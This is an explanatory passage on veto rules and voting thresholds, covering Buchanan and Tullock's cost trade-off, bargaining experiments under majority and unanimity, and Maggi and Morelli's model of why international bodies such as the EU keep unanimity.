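| Engineer decides | 1 metre more than needed | 1.0 |
| Veto, with no barrier as the fallback | Nothing, 4 metres, or 1 metre more than needed | 1.6 |
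| Veto, with 9 metres as the fallback | 1 metre more than needed, up to 9 metres | 0.87 |

The game has other equilibria, some of which do less harm than 1.6. But in every equilibrium described here, the council's mistake is to choose a fallback that makes it want to refuse modest proposals.

With a fallback of 9 metres, the veto becomes useful. If the engineer asks for 6 metres, the council knows that 5 would do, but it agrees because it prefers 6 to 9. If she asks for more than 9, it vetoes, and she gets 9. The veto therefore caps the height at 9 metres, and she has no reason to hide the truth about lower heights. Tymofiy Mylovanov proved in 2008 that a superior who chooses the fallback well can use a veto to achieve the best result available without paying the subordinate.

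The council must also stick to approving or vetoing. If it could amend the proposal, it would cut the engineer's 6 metres to 5, and she would ask for more next time.

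## Choosing between unanimity and a lower threshold

The right number of approvals depends on how often reviewers make mistakes, if they share an aim. When members of a group want different things, requiring another person's consent also protects someone who would lose from the decision, but it lets that person obstruct everyone else.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, starts from a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. This person expects to win some votes and lose others, so has no reason to prefer a rule that favours one faction.

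The next premise is that people can be harmed when they are outvoted, and that this happens less often as the required number of votes rises. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order street repairs at public expense. Each resident weighs their own benefit against only a small share of the cost, so the town spends far too much on streets. If two residents must agree, fewer bad orders get through, and if all must agree, none do, because anyone who would lose can refuse.

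Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, and this burden grows with the number of people who must agree, probably at an increasing rate. When six of ten members must agree, the others can replace a member who asks for exorbitant terms. When all ten must agree, each has a "monopoly of an essential resource", their consent, and can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock count the good deals that never happen as part of this burden.

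The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. The table uses invented figures for a council of ten towns.

| Consents required, of 10 | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Sum | Sum if being outvoted costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 243 |
| 3 | 49 | 1 | 50 | 148 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 31 | 81 |
| 6 | 16 | 11 | 27 | 59 |
| 7 | 9 | 17 | 26 | 44 |
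| 8 | 4 | 26 | 30 | 38 |
| 9 | 1 | 36 | 37 | 39 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The council should require seven consents for ordinary matters and eight for those where an adverse decision does three times as much harm. For the same reason, Buchanan and Tullock expect stricter rules for decisions about property, and mention towns where nearly all of a plot's neighbours must agree before it can be rezoned.

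The voting rule also affects whether the council should handle a matter at all. Suppose each town would lose 35 if the council left the matter alone. A threshold from five to eight would then make the council worth having, but at nine the towns would lose more from haggling than the council saved them.

Nothing in the argument favours a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49.

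They concede that the argument fails where a society has fixed blocs and one of them expects to keep winning, since that bloc would never accept an equal say for the others. The economist Joel Guttman also objects that unanimity can stop a project that brings large gains to most people and a small loss to a few. The usual reply is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is true if they can easily find the right payment, so the difficulty of reaching agreement still matters.

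Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that the sum need not be lowest in the middle either. Suppose that being outvoted costs 60 when one consent is enough, still costs 50 when seven are needed, and costs nothing only at ten. Suppose too that the early consents are the hardest to get, because people join more readily once others have. The cost of agreement might then reach 30 by the third consent and only 40 by the tenth. The sum is 60 at one consent, at least 80 at seven and 40 at ten, so unanimity is best. If getting all ten consents cost 70, the group would do better to leave the matter to individuals. Nguyen also describes cases in which several thresholds tie. Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion that a middling threshold is usually best therefore depends on the shapes of the two curves, which only evidence can settle.

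### Measuring the cost of agreement

Requiring more votes might not cause more delay, because people may hesitate to vote no when their vote alone would block a deal. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 students at Oxford, who divided £20 in groups of three. Passing a division took a majority for half the students and a unanimous vote for the rest. In every round each student proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer chose which proposal's vote would count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. The students played 15 games, with new partners each time.

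In theory, players should agree without delay under either rule. A player who rejects an offer can expect a third of a sum that is a tenth smaller, so an offer of 30 per cent, or slightly more, should be enough to win a vote.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed in the first round | 87% | 70% |
| Offers below 30% that responders rejected | 92% | 100% |
| Offers of about 30% that responders rejected | 48% | 64% |
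| Share that proposers usually asked for | about 60% | 31–40% |

Voters were more likely to reject small offers under unanimity than under majority rule, but offers above 31 per cent were accepted equally often under both. Miller and Vanberg suggest that under majority rule a player who refuses a poor offer risks getting nothing next time. More than three-quarters of majority-rule proposals in the last ten games left one player with nothing, whereas almost every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30 per cent.

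Holding out gained very little. In the 22 cases where a refusal under unanimity counted, the rejected offer averaged 28 per cent. The same players were then offered 32 per cent of a smaller sum, which is about 29 per cent of the original.

The delay also cost little. At these failure rates, the first round costs an average group 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule, a difference of about 11p a person. Someone who cared only about average earnings would narrowly prefer majority rule, while someone who disliked the risk of leaving with nothing might well choose unanimity. The experiment measured only the cost of reaching agreement, because no vote could take money away from anyone.

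### When delay is worth something

Agranov and colleagues let the sum grow, whereas in the Oxford games it could only shrink. They put 288 students in San Diego into groups of three, and each group started with $24 to divide. If a proposal failed or the proposer skipped a turn, there was a 20 per cent chance that the game ended and everyone got nothing. Otherwise the next sum was equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount, $48 in some sessions and $96 in others. In a third set of sessions the sum stayed at $24.

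When the larger sum is $48, a group that always waits for it earns $32 on average, or $10.67 a player. Splitting $24 three ways gives each player $8, so under unanimity somebody should refuse. Under majority rule, two players can split the $24 at the third's expense and get $12 each, more than they would average by waiting. When the larger sum is $96, waiting earns each player $21.33 on average, so even a pair should wait.

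| Larger sum possible | Rule | Groups that did not settle when the sum was $24 | Average earned by a group | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority | 10% | $23.63 | $24 |
| None | Unanimity | 26% | $22.75 | $24 |
| $48 | Majority | 54% | $26.50 | $24 |
| $48 | Unanimity | 80% | $26.13 | $32 |
| $96 | Majority | 73% | $47.13 | $64 |
| $96 | Unanimity | 95% | $56.25 | $64 |

Earnings differed clearly between the unanimity and majority groups only in the $96 sessions. In the $48 sessions, the unanimity groups waited more often, as they should have, but the game ended early for 30 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of the majority groups. Agranov and colleagues attribute part of this gap to bad luck.

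When the $24 couldn't grow, an equal three-way split of it passed at least 97 per cent of the time under both rules. When the sum could grow to $96, the same split still passed 97 per cent of the time under majority rule but only 35 per cent under unanimity. Voters under majority rule accepted the small, certain share, probably because they feared that others would leave them out of the larger one. When unanimity groups in these sessions rejected a division of the $24, a single player had cast the deciding vote 74 per cent of the time.

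In both experiments, people refused offers more often when everyone had to consent, and in San Diego they did so even when the sum was fixed. Refusing wastes money when the sum is shrinking, but it can keep a group from settling too early when the sum may grow. A refusal helps only if a better offer follows. In Ali's language-model games, which allowed only one offer, unanimity mostly left the groups with their fallbacks.

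Communication also matters. The San Diego students could exchange messages before each proposal, and the Oxford students could not. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity*, found that letting people talk removed the waste under unanimity and led them to equal splits. But in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, where every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end, groups that needed unanimity talked longer, so communication is a good remedy for groups that have time for it.

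Buchanan and Tullock also expected unanimity to get much worse as groups grow. In a calculation by van Elteren and Kleshnina, 29 parties must all let a proposal pass, and one of them thinks that each of the others, deciding independently, has an even chance of doing so. For that party to let the proposal pass, it must be worth about 270 million times what the party would gain by vetoing it. But in an experiment by Miller and Vanberg, which Agranov and colleagues describe, delay under unanimity did not depend on committee size.

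### Why so many organisations keep unanimity

Unanimity is popular among states, which use it in NATO and the World Trade Organization, even though it may be slow. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, attribute this to the lack of anyone to enforce a vote. An outvoted government is still sovereign, and it will carry out a decision it opposed only if refusing would leave it worse off.

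Maggi and Morelli's model can be illustrated with three towns that face a new joint project every year. The project succeeds only if all three carry it out, and it is then worth 50 to each. Carrying it out costs a town either 25 or 60, with equal probability, and only that town knows which. (The benefit and costs are from their own example, multiplied by 50.) A low-cost town gains 25 from a successful project, and a high-cost town loses 10.

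Under unanimity the project goes ahead one year in eight, and each town gains 3.1 a year on average. If two votes are enough, it goes ahead half the time and the average gain is 8.1. All three towns would choose majority rule in advance.

The difficulty comes in a year when two towns vote yes and the third has the high cost. If the third town refuses to take part, it saves 10. If its refusal ends all cooperation, it loses an average of 8.1 in every later year. Suppose it values each year at δ times the year before. It complies if

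10 ≤ 8.1 × δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.55. Below that, the majority's decisions would not be carried out, and unanimity is the best the towns can do. Unanimity needs no such condition, because no town ever has to pay for a project it opposed.

A compromise quota doesn't help. If nine of ten towns must agree instead of six, a town that loses the vote still saves 10 by refusing, and it has less to lose because fewer worthwhile projects pass. In the model, the best rule is therefore either unanimity or the majority that would be best with outside enforcement.

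The weight δ depends on patience, but it is also lower for a government that may soon lose office and for an organisation that seldom makes decisions. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rule in organisations that make decisions often and have stable member governments.

They also expect majority rule among members with similar interests, even though such members agree more often and would seem to need it less. Suppose the three towns have the same cost in half of all years. Unanimity then brings each town 7.8 a year, nearly as much as the 10.3 from majority rule. But majority rule becomes easier to sustain, and the required δ falls to 0.49, because cooperation is worth more and a town that breaks it loses more.

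Higher stakes favor unanimity instead. Suppose half of all projects are more sensitive, with costs of 15 or 70, so that an outvoted town loses 20. If δ is between 0.62 and 0.68, the towns do best with unanimity on sensitive projects and majority rule on the rest. The European Union divides its decisions in roughly this way, keeping unanimity for foreign policy.

The threat behind the condition may be too severe to believe, because after a refusal the towns would have good reason to go back to unanimity instead of ending cooperation. The refuser would then lose only 5 a year, and δ would have to be at least 0.67. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge the problem and suggest expelling the refuser, which would hurt the remaining members much less than ending cooperation.

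The model also assumes that every town is equally likely to lose a vote. A town that always had the high cost would lose 10 every time it complied, so it would refuse however patient it was. In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, Caro-Burnett (2020) extends the model to unequal members and finds that the best rule without enforcement gives them different voting weights. Under some conditions, the best rule gives votes only to a council, whose membership can rotate much like the Security Council's.

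The European Community faced the compliance problem in 1965, when France stopped attending Council meetings, partly because majority voting was about to apply to more subjects. France returned in January 1966 after the Luxembourg compromise, which in practice let a government with important interests at stake insist that talks continue until everyone agreed. The treaty's voting rule did not change, but for years governments seldom used it to outvote one another.

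### What it costs to get round a refusal

The simplest remedy for blocking is a qualified majority, which requires more than half of the members to agree but not all of them. The members who lose the vote bear the burden, and the rule works best where a court will hold them to the result, as with the collective action clauses in government bonds. Without a court, the members must care enough about future payoffs to comply, which means their discount factor δ must be high enough.

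A group can instead let unwilling members stay out. Suppose the towns' project is worth 50 to each participant if all three join, 33 if two do and 17 if only one does. When two towns have the low cost, they can go ahead without the third and gain 8 each, for a total of 16. If the third had been made to join, they would have gained 25 each and it would have lost 10, for a total of 40. The opt-out spares the third town this loss but more than halves the total gain. Maggi and Morelli find that this kind of smaller coalition is the best that impatient members can achieve, provided that outsiders don't share in the benefit. Their example is the euro, which the United Kingdom stayed out of without gaining much from it. An opt-out from a flood barrier would encourage free-riding, because the barrier protects everyone behind it.

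Side payments can keep every town in the project. If the two willing towns each pay the third 3.33 once the project is done, the third loses only 3.33 by complying, and the required δ falls from 0.55 to 0.29. However, the willing towns might refuse to pay afterwards, since nobody can enforce the payment either. A willing town might also vote no to collect the money. With three towns, it would expect to lose by doing this, because its vote often decides whether the project happens. In a group of a hundred, one false objection would rarely stop the project, so a willing member would usually gain by objecting.

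An organisation can also let vetoes expire. In one version of Maggi and Morelli's model, an organisation admits new members over time, and for some values of δ it does best to start with unanimity and switch to majority rule later. Suppose the three towns have a δ of 0.5, which is too low for majority rule. If two more towns join and the larger project is worth 55 to each, an outvoted town loses only 5, and three-of-five voting holds for any δ above 0.34. If the benefit had stayed at 50, the five towns would have needed a δ of 0.59, so enlargement helps only if it makes the project more valuable.

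Members can most easily agree on an expiry date for the unanimity rule at the start, when they don't yet know who will want to block what. But that date may arrive before the organisation is valuable enough for outvoted members to obey its decisions. If members instead wait until it is valuable enough before lowering the threshold, those who have come to rely on their vetoes can block the change.

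The euro area's fiscal compact, the treaty on budget discipline that 25 governments signed after the British veto, combined several of these remedies. The Czech Republic did not sign either (Vaughne Miller 2012, *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union*). Successive drafts required nine, then 15, then 12 of the 17 euro countries to ratify the treaty before it took effect (Kreilinger 2012). Blocking it would therefore have taken nine, then three, then six refusals, so no single country had a veto.

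Ireland, the one signatory to hold a referendum, therefore could not have stopped the treaty by voting no. It would have lost access to new loans from the euro area's rescue fund, which were open only to countries that ratified. In May 2012 about 60 per cent of Irish voters voted yes.

Most of the bargaining over the fiscal compact took place earlier, across six drafts. Negotiators can win over a government that objects to a clause by compromising on the clause or by giving the government something elsewhere. They can also narrow the clause or make it vaguer until the government accepts it, which is mainly what they did here. Governments that might have refused to sign let the treaty go ahead, but it bound them to less than the first draft would have, and its vague wording left them room to disagree later about what they had promised.
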